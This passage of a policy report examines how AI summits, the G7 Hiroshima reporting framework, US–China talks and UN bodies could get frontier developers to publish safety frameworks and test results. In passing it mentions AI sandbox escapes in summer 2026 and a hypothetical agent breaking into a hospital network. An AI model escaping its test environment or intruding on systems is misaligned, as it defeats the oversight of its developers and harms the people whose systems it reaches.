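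Publicity gives a pledge some of its force, because signing brings a company good coverage and journalists can later quote the promise back to it. Access to leaders matters too, but mostly when they are leaders the company needs. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan on independent audits and internal controls after a roundtable with President Trump, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. About six weeks later, when President Macron of France announced a declaration on similar subjects, Google and Meta were not among the signatories. No foreign developer signed the White House plan, which illustrates why a national meeting can't replace an international one.

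Setting a deadline is probably the most effective way to get companies to write safety frameworks. The Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish theirs. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft did so that month, and xAI published a draft.

But the summits have no penalty for companies that miss the deadline or break other pledges. They also have no secretariat to track pledges and follow up with companies, such as Mistral, that have not published a framework. Each host builds its own team and chooses its own theme, then hands over to a government with other interests.

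A host also has less leverage when companies get the publicity before they publish. In Seoul, companies got the publicity in May 2024 but had nine months to publish the promised document, and by then the host had nothing left to offer. Britain had used the opposite order at Bletchley, where most of the companies published before the summit opened.

### Seoul: one Chinese signature, then three

Of the Chinese companies that the drafters of the Seoul commitments approached, only Z.ai signed in time for the summit. Singer doesn't explain why the others didn't sign, but says it was not necessarily for lack of interest.

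One plausible explanation is that the text had no Chinese sponsor. Singer points out that an idea gains legitimacy in China if people can trace it to Chinese roots, and that Beijing often launches its own version of an international project before joining the original. Beijing announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. Chinese companies had no domestic version of the Seoul text until December 2024, seven months after the summit.

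The Chinese government had also stayed out of the Seoul Declaration, which ten countries and the European Union endorsed at the same summit. A large company might not want to sign a foreign safety text at a meeting where its own government had signed nothing. Z.ai was a start-up that sold mainly to businesses, and Singer ranks it third in that part of the Chinese market. It may have had more to gain from a safety credential than a company like Tencent, whose customers were mostly consumers. This explanation is a guess based on only one company.

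The UK government updated its page for the commitments on February 7, 2025, to add new organisations. The page lists no other updates since it was published, so the government presumably added all four later signatories that day, including 01.AI and MiniMax from China, although the companies may have agreed earlier.

The Paris summit opened three days later. If 01.AI and MiniMax signed at about the time of the update, they had almost no chance of meeting the deadline they accepted. A host that adds companies late should give them their own deadline. Otherwise they start out by missing it, which makes it easier to ignore the commitment altogether.

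### Paris: the deadline passes

By the end of February 2025, about 11 of the 20 signatories had at least a draft framework. The deadline had prompted a rush of documents, but almost none followed, and METR counted only 12 that December.

The governments in Paris did little about the missing frameworks. Their closing statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*, commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but said only "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". It did not list the frameworks already received or set a new date for the rest. It named several later meetings, including the World AI Conference in Shanghai, as chances for governments to follow up on their own commitments, but not as occasions to press companies for the missing frameworks.

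France was in a weak position to complain, because its best-known AI developer, Mistral, was one of the companies without a framework. Britain had helped to create the commitments but did not sign the Paris statement. The British government thought the statement was unclear on global governance and too weak on national security, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Carnegie India. The United States did not sign either, and its vice president used the summit to criticise European regulation and argue for more attention to AI's opportunities.

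Before the summit, Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would join in Paris and publish frameworks alongside Western ones. Two had joined by then, but no Chinese company had published a framework.

### New Delhi: more countries and a different subject

India was the first country in the Global South to host one of these summits. Its summit drew delegations from more than 100 countries, and 13 developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Singh and colleagues list Amazon among the signatories, and The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* lists Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft. Four Indian developers also signed: Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

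The companies promised to publish statistics on how people use their AI systems "by the next AI Summit", which will be in Geneva. The statistics will be drawn from anonymised and aggregated data and are meant to help governments understand the effects on jobs and skills. The companies also promised to test how well their systems work in different languages and cultural settings, especially those that developers have neglected. There is no deadline for these tests, and companies can choose the languages, benchmarks and systems.

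The table compares the four summits. Singh and colleagues counted how often each declaration referred to AI safety.

| Summit | Who endorsed the declaration | References to "AI safety" | What developers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 15 | Seven published safety policies at Britain's request |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 14 | 16 promised safety frameworks, and four joined later |
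| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 | Frameworks fell due, with no new joint pledge on severe risks |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 92 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | 0 | 13 promised usage statistics and multilingual tests |

Between the Seoul and New Delhi summits, the number of countries represented grew, but the number of companies signing fell from 16 to 13, and their commitments no longer addressed severe risk. The New Delhi signatories included four developers from India, which had none in Seoul.

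#### Two readings of the trade

Singh and colleagues see the change as progress. They say the earlier summits mostly addressed questions that matter to the countries building frontier models, while India asked how AI could improve farming, health care and schools elsewhere. Britain, the United States, China and Russia all endorsed the result, and no earlier host had won the endorsement of all four. Safety still received some attention, as a working group proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of testing resources for the Global South. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding agreements, according to *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026).

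Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute took the opposite view, telling Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control more urgently than ever, but that none of it had reached the official outcome. Some attendees thought the event was more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting. India's electronics minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years, and a government negotiating such investment is unlikely to publicly list companies that have broken their promises.

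Brakel's reading is more accurate on safety reporting. Endorsement by 92 countries is impressive, but was easier to get because the declaration required so little. The American companies promised nothing new on severe risks, and the hosts did not use the summit to ask for the frameworks that were by then a year late. Sarvam and the other Indian developers matter less here, since their models were some way behind the frontier.

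The favourable reading has some merit, though. Four Indian developers have now promised to publish something by a certain date, so the next host knows whom to contact. The multilingual tests could also cover severe risks with little extra work. A model that refuses to explain a dangerous procedure in English may explain it in Marathi, and a company already testing its model in Marathi could add a few questions about such procedures.

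A summit declaration can include many countries and still focus on safety. China and India both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentioned AI safety more often than any later summit declaration. But signing it meant agreeing that the risks existed, which is easier for governments than getting their companies to publish thresholds.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

Severe risk returned to the agenda nine months after New Delhi, at a much smaller meeting. On November 9 Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video, and announced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies signed it, along with France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

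The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Mistral, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Sakana AI. The last five are headquartered outside the United States and the United Kingdom. Sakana's signature is especially useful because no Japanese developer signed in Seoul.

The promises are closer to safety reporting than anything in the New Delhi text. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that developers agreed to tell the public about their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and to build in ways of shutting them down. Signatories will also publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in standard formats and collect them in one public repository. The evaluations should focus particularly on cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological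 and nuclear weapons.

A common format would make safety reports much easier for readers to compare, since they now have to compare a 200-page system card from one company with a paragraph from another. It would also help small developers, which could fill in a form instead of designing a report from scratch.

However, the signatories of the Paris Call set no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked force. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. A deadline was the one feature of the Seoul commitments that clearly worked, and the Paris Call doesn't have one. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the Seoul commitments among the efforts it builds on, but Mistral was able to sign it without having kept its Seoul promise.

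Neither China nor the United States signed, although the US Treasury secretary took part. The declaration lacks dates and remains open to new signatories, so the Geneva summit would be an obvious place to add both.

### Preparations for Geneva

The Geneva AI Summit will take place at the Palexpo conference centre on June 21 and 22, 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are to use AI for prosperity and progress for all, and to foster "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The word "safe" has returned, but it describes how AI is used, and a government could satisfy both priorities without mentioning biological weapons. The office also says the agenda can still change in response to new developments, which gives advocates some chance to add safety reporting.

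The Federal Office of Communications has led the public consultations. The government appointed Fabiola Gianotti as the summit's delegate to shape its direction, bring in senior participants and encourage concrete results. Gianotti ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. That experience may be relevant to an idea in the Carnegie India collection, a CERN-like institution that would independently audit AI models for countries and start-ups that can't afford their own audits. Such an institution could not open by June, but the summit could commission a plan for it.

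NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* reports that the summit will run back-to-back with AI for Good, an annual UN event, and that the Swiss minister Albert Rosti wants it to establish stable processes for international dialogue. Earlier pledges were forgotten between summits, so this goal may matter more than either official priority.

#### What the consultations produced

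*Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace, 2026) summarises 55 written submissions and a roundtable of 42 people that Swiss officials helped to moderate in Zürich on April 1, 2026. Contributors were tired of declarations and wanted things people could use afterwards, such as audit templates and formats for incident reports. They recommended that Switzerland set up a way before the summit to track results, and that it treat industry as a partner in designing them.

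Severe risk was not one of the five priority areas in the summary, although reporting templates would fit under "practical governance tools". Amazon's cloud business and NVIDIA had representatives at the roundtable, but neither Mistral nor any Chinese developer did. One written submission argued that Switzerland should engage China actively, because its neutrality is credible only if it engages both China and the US. This argument deserves more weight than a single submission normally would, since Switzerland may be able to invite DeepSeek and Anthropic to the same meeting without either company having to justify its attendance at home.

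More than 65 people from five regions joined an online workshop with the Federal Office of Communications on May 6. Their top priority was human rights, and they wanted the summit to give more attention to current harms such as biometric surveillance. But their ideas on accountability would work for any subject. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026), participants wanted a public register that gives each commitment a named owner and a timeline, reviews between summits, and some form of independent monitoring. Participants from Asia asked whether anyone in Geneva would track progress on promises from earlier summits.

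The Swiss officials said they were considering how to make the summit series more permanent without duplicating other forums, but they had not endorsed a register. If they create one, its first entries could be the New Delhi usage statistics, which are due in Geneva, and the missing Seoul frameworks, which will be 28 months late by then.

### A working sequence for a host

A summit host that wanted more companies to publish could take these six steps in order. The dates are for the Geneva summit, which is six and a half months away.

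#### List the developers

The host starts by drawing up a public list of the companies it intends to ask for commitments, chosen by what their models can do. For the Geneva summit, the list would include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral, along with the leading American companies. Officials should contact each company privately a week or two before the list is published, so that none of them learns of the request from a journalist.

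Britain's 2023 request is only a partial precedent, and no summit host appears to have published a list based on measured capability. The likely failure is political, since governments will lobby to add a favoured domestic company or remove an embarrassing one, and the host may quietly shrink the list to companies that have already agreed. A written rule, with test scores beside each company's name, would make such changes harder to hide.

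#### Start early

Chinese companies need time to consult officials, and all companies need time to write their documents. The Swiss could circulate a draft in English, Chinese and French in January, hold talks in Beijing, Seoul and Abu Dhabi by March, and settle the text in April. Companies would publish their first documents by early June, so they could present them in Geneva, as companies did at Bletchley, instead of promising there to write them.

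The British request shows that a few weeks can be enough for a company that already has a safety team, but one that has to ask a ministry first may need longer. The likely failure is that officials spend the spring arranging speakers and seating and don't send out the text until May. In that case, the host should ask only for test results in June and set an autumn date for frameworks.

#### Offer graded requests

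The Seoul summit used the same text for every company, whether it was OpenAI or a research institute with small models. A host could instead use the ladder of requests and start higher up for developers near the frontier.

No summit has let developers start with different safety commitments and add more over time. The nearest precedent is the EU Code of Practice, which let xAI sign a single chapter. The danger is that every company will pick the easiest request, take the publicity and stop there. The companies that made the New Delhi commitments can choose their own languages and benchmarks, and some will probably choose easy ones. The summit host, rather than the company, should therefore decide which request each developer starts with, and each request should come with a date for the next.

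#### Let domestic bodies co-sponsor

Companies seem to sign more readily when their own government is involved. South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, and Naver and Samsung signed. Four Indian developers signed in New Delhi, and Mistral signed Macron's declaration. Part of the reason is that hosts know and invite their local companies, but that is also an argument for having more hosts.

Switzerland has no leading frontier developer to protect, though this also means it has no local one to sign up. It could ask China's AI Industry Alliance to issue the same commitment text in Chinese under its own name, and ask bodies in South Korea, the Gulf and Japan to do likewise. Companies could then sign at home and have their names read out in Geneva.

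No single company text has yet had several national sponsors. The closest case is a warning, because the alliance's own commitments left out the thresholds and published frameworks agreed in Seoul. Sponsors could adapt the introduction and legal references, as long as every version kept the same short annex specifying what to publish and when.

#### Publish a progress table

Before the summit opens, the host would publish a table of what each company promised and what it has done. Outside groups such as METR have kept such tables, but no summit host has. Participants in the May workshop suggested several models for the table, including the traffic-light colours used to track recommendations from the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members examine one another's human rights records.

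A few rows of a Geneva table might look like this. The colours are illustrative judgements.

| Company | Promise | Due | What exists | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Safety framework (Seoul) | February 2025 | A framework with capability thresholds | Green |
| Cohere | Safety framework (Seoul) | February 2025 | A framework without capability thresholds | Amber |
| Naver | Safety framework (Seoul) | February 2025 | A framework whose 2026 version dropped the rule against releasing the riskiest systems | Amber |
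| Mistral | Safety framework (Seoul) | February 2025 | None found in June 2026 | Red |
| Z.ai | Safety framework (Seoul) | February 2025 | Hacking scores and a staged release, but no framework | Red |
| Sarvam AI | Usage statistics (New Delhi) | June 2027 | Not yet due | None |

The colours will cause most of the arguments. They track companies' promises, not their overall care, so Z.ai is red and Cohere is amber even though Z.ai has published hacking scores that Cohere's framework does not call for. Diplomats will also be tempted to change a friendly country's rating from red to amber. The host could reduce both problems by having an outside group fill in the table, giving companies two weeks to correct mistakes, and linking to the evidence in every row. If the colours prove too contentious, the host can drop them and keep the column on what exists.

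#### Hand follow-up to a standing body

After the summit, somebody has to maintain the table, write to companies that are late and pass the file to the next host. The United Arab Emirates and Japan have both told Switzerland they would like to host future summits. If the Emirates hosts next, it will have to deal with any framework still missing from its own Technology Innovation Institute.

No body has ever had this job for the summit pledges. ABC Color reports that the Paris Call signatories want to use the work of an international network of government testing institutes. The network has technical staff and could judge whether a test result is meaningful. Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reported a more ambitious proposal that Altman made at a lunch with G7 leaders in June 2026. He asked for an international forum to set accepted standards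 for testing and analyse risks impartially. Britain could also take up the subject in 2027, when it chairs the G20, which includes China.

The US government is the most likely obstacle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI in New Delhi, and Singh and colleagues think the leading AI countries have little interest in a global watchdog. A body with the power to inspect companies would therefore probably fail. One that only keeps a public register would be harder to object to, and two or three people in Geneva could run it. It could still lapse if its money came from one host's summit budget, so the Swiss should secure several years of funding from more than one government before June.

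## Using the G7 reporting framework, US–China talks and UN bodies

Between AI summits, nobody is responsible for following up with companies that are late to report, but several other channels remain available. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a questionnaire for the G7 and publishes every company's answers, though Chinese companies are not eligible. The US–China talks and the UN bodies include China, but neither was set up to publish company reports.

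### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In 2023 the G7 countries, under Japan's presidency, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Its 11 actions range from assessing risks before release to labelling AI-generated material. The OECD opened its questionnaire on the code in February 2025. On May 28, 2026, it released version 2.0, which is simpler and mixes tick-boxes with written answers.

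#### What the questionnaire asks

Version 2.0 keeps the original seven sections but changes some of the questions, according to a June 2026 guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

| Section | What a company explains | Use for judging severe risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | How it classifies risks, tests models and decides to release them | High |
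| 2. Risk management and information security | How it reduces risks, isolates its tests, and protects data and systems | High, especially on theft and sandbox escapes |
| 3. Transparency reporting | What it publishes about its models' abilities, limits and test results | Moderate, because it can lead readers to system cards |
| 4. Governance and incident management | Who is responsible, how it trains staff, and how it records and shares incidents | Moderate |
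| 5. Content authentication | How people can recognise AI systems and AI-generated material | Low |
| 6. Research and investment | What safety research it does or supports | Low |
| 7. Human and global interests | Its work on education, health, climate and similar goals | None |

The first section improved the most. The original form, OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had no question about thresholds. Question 1A of OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* asks how a company defines the threshold at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable unless reduced, and cites the Seoul commitments as an example. Question 2A asks who can approve a release, what evidence they need and which safeguards must be in place.

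The original form already included a question about when and how companies test in secure environments. Version 2.0 adds checkboxes for isolated test environments, activity logs and limits on internet access. Readers have good reason to look at those answers first after the sandbox escapes of summer 2026.

#### How a company submits a report

The company fills in an online form. The OECD estimates in *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that this takes three to four hours, depending on how easily staff can find the information. That is optimistic for a large company whose lawyers will review every answer, but filling in the form is still much less work than writing a safety framework.

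The company attests that its answers are accurate. OECD staff check that it is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not check whether the answers are true. They then publish the report in full.

The OECD can privately ask a company for supporting evidence. It can also remove a company from its list of participants for giving inaccurate answers, acting against its own report or going more than a year without a new one. The summit pledges have no such penalty, but inaccurate answers can lead to removal only if somebody notices them.

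#### Who has reported

At the end of November 2026, the OECD database held 25 reports from the first cycle and 35 from the latest one.

| Country | First cycle (2025) | Latest cycle (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
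| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| China | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **25** | **35** |

By this count, organisations outside the United States publish four-fifths of the reports. Few of these organisations build frontier models, so this is not a true reversal of the gap in safety frameworks. The ten French reports include one from RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and one from Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. South Korea's two come from Fayston Preparatory School and a start-up called By My Side Labs, while Naver and Samsung have never filed one.

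Of the nine Seoul signatories based outside the United States, only Cohere has filed a report. Among American developers, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI filed in both cycles, and Google appears to have done so too. Meta and xAI have not filed.

Japan has the steadiest record, with Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT and Rakuten reporting in both cycles. Japan launched the Hiroshima process and its government publishes a guide to filling in the form, so companies there have a patriotic reason to take part and some help with the form. French participation jumped in the year France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0. Both cases suggest that a government can attract more companies when it treats the framework as its own project, though not necessarily those with the most dangerous models.

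Keeping companies in the G7 reporting framework has been harder. Nine of the original 25, including Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, had not filed again by the end of November. All nine had gone more than a year without a new report, so the OECD could have delisted them.

Pledges haven't been very reliable either. OECD (2026) names more than 50 organisations that promised to use the new version, but only about 20 of them had a report in the database six months later. Mistral was one of those without a report. To file one, it would have to answer a question that mentions the Seoul commitments, so a reminder from the OECD might also prompt some progress on its overdue framework.

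#### How much a report says about severe risk

A Hiroshima report can contain a lot of detail or almost none. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) contains almost none. In its section on identifying risks, seven of the eight answers refer readers to Anthropic's website, and the other is "yes". This did little harm because the website had the details, but a company with no such documents could give equally short answers and leave readers with nothing to follow up.

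*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the first 24 reports, which ran from nine to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. The paper concluded that freedom over length and scope drew in a wide range of organisations but made their reports hard to compare. Some of the companies objected when researchers at the University of Tokyo suggested scoring the reports.

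The tick-boxes should make companies easier to compare. A company can tick one to say that it has set dangerous-capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, so the OECD could now publish a list of the model developers that ticked it. But in the written question about thresholds, a company that has none can describe its general decision process instead. Suppose one developer writes that a committee weighs the severity of each risk, and another writes that it will withhold a model's weights if novices with the model complete twice as many steps of a simulated biological attack as novices without it. Both answers would pass the OECD's check, but readers could learn only from the second what would stop a release.

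Even a full report under the G7 framework describes what a company does now. Unlike a safety framework, it doesn't commit the company to anything if a future test goes badly. The report can link to system cards but can't replace them, because it comes out once a year and a developer may release several models in that time.

The questionnaire is most useful as a first draft of a framework, because answering its questions on thresholds, release decisions and safeguards properly takes much of the thinking that a framework requires. Naver could use it to reinstate its testing interval, and the OECD would publish the answer alongside those of OpenAI and Cohere.

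#### Whether companies elsewhere can join

To report under the G7 framework, a company must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or in a place that has formally adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. The Global Partnership is an intergovernmental group that now works through the OECD. Infosys, an Indian technology company, qualifies under these rules, although India belongs to neither the G7 nor the OECD. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute would first need to ask whether the United Arab Emirates qualifies.

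China meets none of the three conditions. A Chinese developer might try reporting through a subsidiary in Japan, but staff at a sales office in Tokyo may know little about how engineers in Hangzhou test the models.

The G7 could open the framework to any developer, since the OECD doesn't vouch for the reports. The change would take little effort, and Alibaba might find it useful for reassuring European customers. But Beijing objects to small groups of countries writing rules for everyone else, and the G7 is a clear example of such a group. Most Chinese companies would probably stay away unless their government approved.

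A better approach may be for China's AI Industry Alliance to put the G7 framework's questions on thresholds and release decisions into a Chinese form and publish the answers on its own website. Readers could then compare DeepSeek's answers with Anthropic's, and DeepSeek would not have to join anything connected with the G7.

### The US–China dialogue

#### What the leaders agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024. They issued no joint statement and did not meet again on the subject for two years. The two governments agreed to resume talks when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry confirmed on May 19 that they would launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

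The announcement did not say what the dialogue would cover. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke more broadly of a race to the top on safety. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but the next publicly reported discussions came in September, alongside trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called them candid and constructive, which are standard diplomatic terms.

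President Xi's visit to Washington later that month produced more definite results. The governments set up a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI, to discuss the technology's risks and benefits. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that they also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House gave no starting date for the channel. The Greek news site InfoCom noted that the White House also did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

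The governments planned another round of the dialogue for November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The published agenda does not include company disclosure. The closest item is an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, which Bessent said he expected in remarks made shortly before the Shenzhen meeting and quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Governments could exchange these practices without any company publishing its test results.

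#### Who leads for each side

The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team at the 2024 talks with China. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team, with support from the cyberspace regulator, the industry ministry and other agencies. Geopolitechs took this as a sign that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington treated them as a security matter.

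In 2026 Bessent has been the main American voice on the dialogue. China does not seem to have publicly named a lead. The choice of lead matters for reporting because Chinese diplomats don't regulate AI companies. If the foreign ministry leads again, it could agree to publish test results and then have to persuade the cyberspace regulator and the industry ministry, which have their own rules and habits of secrecy.

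The American side has a similar problem. CAISI, not the Treasury, tests models, and it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the restrictions on selling chips to China. A Chinese developer might hesitate to send that department a frank account of its model's hacking ability.

#### The case that an understanding would unlock Chinese reports

Chinese companies mostly do what the state asks on safety. If the US and Chinese governments agreed on a list of tests to run before release, Chinese regulators could pass it to every large developer at once, and publishing the results would no longer look like giving in to American critics.

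Some Chinese experts already support sharing AI safety information with the United States. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who favours a mutual exchange of incident reports and methods for evaluating models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggests technical exchanges on safety testing and talks about common terms. Neither speaks for the government, but Concordia AI notes that such views help shape the debate in China.

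The incident channel could be of more practical help. If an agent built on a Chinese model broke into an American hospital's network, the developer would have to notice and tell Beijing before Beijing could warn Washington, and the two governments would need to agree on what counts as serious. Once they had written that definition down, they could turn it into a public incident form by adding a few lines.

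The earlier talks also show that a meeting with few immediate results can lead to later agreement. Six months after the 2024 session ended without a joint statement, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

#### The case that rivalry will prevent it

Trump has been fairly blunt about the limits. After the September summit, he said the United States was well ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In Shenzhen, he opposed any form of "globalist regulation" of AI.

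American policy has moved the same way. On November 16, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected. The day after the meeting, Bessent said that America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If a Chinese company had published a high hacking score that week, he could have cited it as evidence of the danger.

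The US goal of keeping powerful models from non-state actors also conflicts with open release. US officials may therefore care more about stopping the next open-weight release than getting a good report on it. Cai has warned against using security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, and says China would not accept compliance frameworks that the United States defines alone.

US–China talks could also succeed without the public learning anything. The two governments have not put their own agreement on military AI in writing, so they are unlikely to insist that companies publish test results. They may prefer to exchange the information privately, and a developer that has told both governments could see no need to tell anyone else.

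For the next year or so, the objections are stronger. The nuclear statement concerned something each government controls directly, and it required neither to reveal anything. Company reports would require both to reveal information, at a time when American officials treat evidence of a dangerous Chinese model as a reason for restrictions. The talks could still remove that obstacle. Washington could promise not to put a company on the entity list solely because of a test result the company had published, and Beijing could let its companies use a short common list of tests. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 in Miami in December, but that is probably too soon for either step.

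### Bodies that China is more likely to accept

China wants the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI, while the United States has avoided endorsing that approach. Beijing would therefore find it easier to allow reports to a UN body than to anything run by the G7, but American support for a UN body might be harder to get.

#### The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Its main job is to produce an annual summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, over an American objection.

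The panel has no power to inspect a company or demand documents, and its reports are not supposed to tell governments what to do. But it needs evidence, and developers have a good deal of it. The panel could send every frontier developer the same short list of questions about dangerous-capability tests and print the replies in an annex, with a blank beside each company that didn't answer. A Chinese developer would find it harder to dismiss a request from the panel as an American one. Some member states might complain that publishing the blanks was more of a judgement than a summary.

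The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for governments, companies, researchers and others. Every UN member can take part. The resolution scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027, and limited both the dialogue and the panel to non-military AI. Countries can use the dialogue to compare policies and discuss the panel's findings. It would be a poor place to keep company reports, since a meeting of a couple of days can't maintain a database, but governments could use it to ask why parts of the annex are still blank.

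#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and the government suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Beijing presented it as a way to coordinate rules and help developing countries share in the technology. President Xi promoted it again at the Asia-Pacific summit that autumn, when it was still a plan. It is unclear which countries have since formally joined, or whether the organisation will have any role in overseeing companies.

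Chinese developers could use this channel with less political risk than any of the others. It could publish their test results in Chinese and English, and it might also reach developers in Asia, Africa and the Gulf that have no reason to look to the G7. If Beijing treats it as a showcase, the channel's staff will be under some pressure to make sure there are reports to publish.

That pressure might not make the reports candid. An organisation that China founded and hosts would struggle to publish a bad result about a leading Chinese company, just as France found it awkward to complain about Mistral. Few American companies would file there, so its database and the OECD's could each end up covering a different half of the frontier companies.

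Two databases would be fine if they used the same questions. The OECD's form is already public, and about five items would be enough: the model's exact version, the dangerous-capability tests, the scores, the threshold and what the company did next. Each organisation could add its own preface and principles. Researchers could then combine the answers in one spreadsheet, regardless of relations between the governments. Someone might quietly drop the threshold, however, as Chinese companies did when they wrote their own version of the Seoul commitments. Anyone promoting a common form should be willing to compromise on almost everything else before the threshold.

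The table compares the channels as they stood in early December 2026.

| Channel | Who can take part | What the public gets | Who follows up | Prospects for Chinese company reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Organisations based in eligible countries, which do not include China | Full reports in a searchable database | OECD staff, who check that reports are complete but not that they are true | Poor, unless the G7 changes the rules or a Chinese body copies the questions |
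| US–China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | Brief official statements | The two governments, with another leaders' meeting due in December | Poor in the short term, but it could reduce the fear of sanctions |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | An annual summary of evidence | The panel, which cannot demand company documents | Fair, if it asks every developer the same questions |
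| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and others | A yearly public discussion | Governments, at the next meeting | Weak as a place to file reports, useful for asking about missing ones |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Countries that join China's initiative, with current membership unclear | No established system of company reports | Unclear | Good for participation, doubtful for candour |

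## Checking whether the reports are real and useful

A company can publish a safety framework that commits it to almost nothing, or test results that nobody else can confirm. Outsiders can grade what it wrote and look for evidence that it kept its promises. If it has published nothing, they can still test any of its models that are available.

### Grading the text

SaferAI, the French non-profit that helped G42 write its framework, has graded frameworks in unusual detail. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 companies on METR's list against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 scores, they quote the framework, explain their reasoning and suggest an improvement, so a company that disagrees can see what to dispute.

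The criteria fall into four groups:

- risk identification, which includes looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet;
- risk analysis and evaluation, meaning how much risk the company accepts and how it measures it;
- risk treatment, meaning the safeguards and the checks that they work;
- risk governance, meaning who decides and who can challenge the decision.

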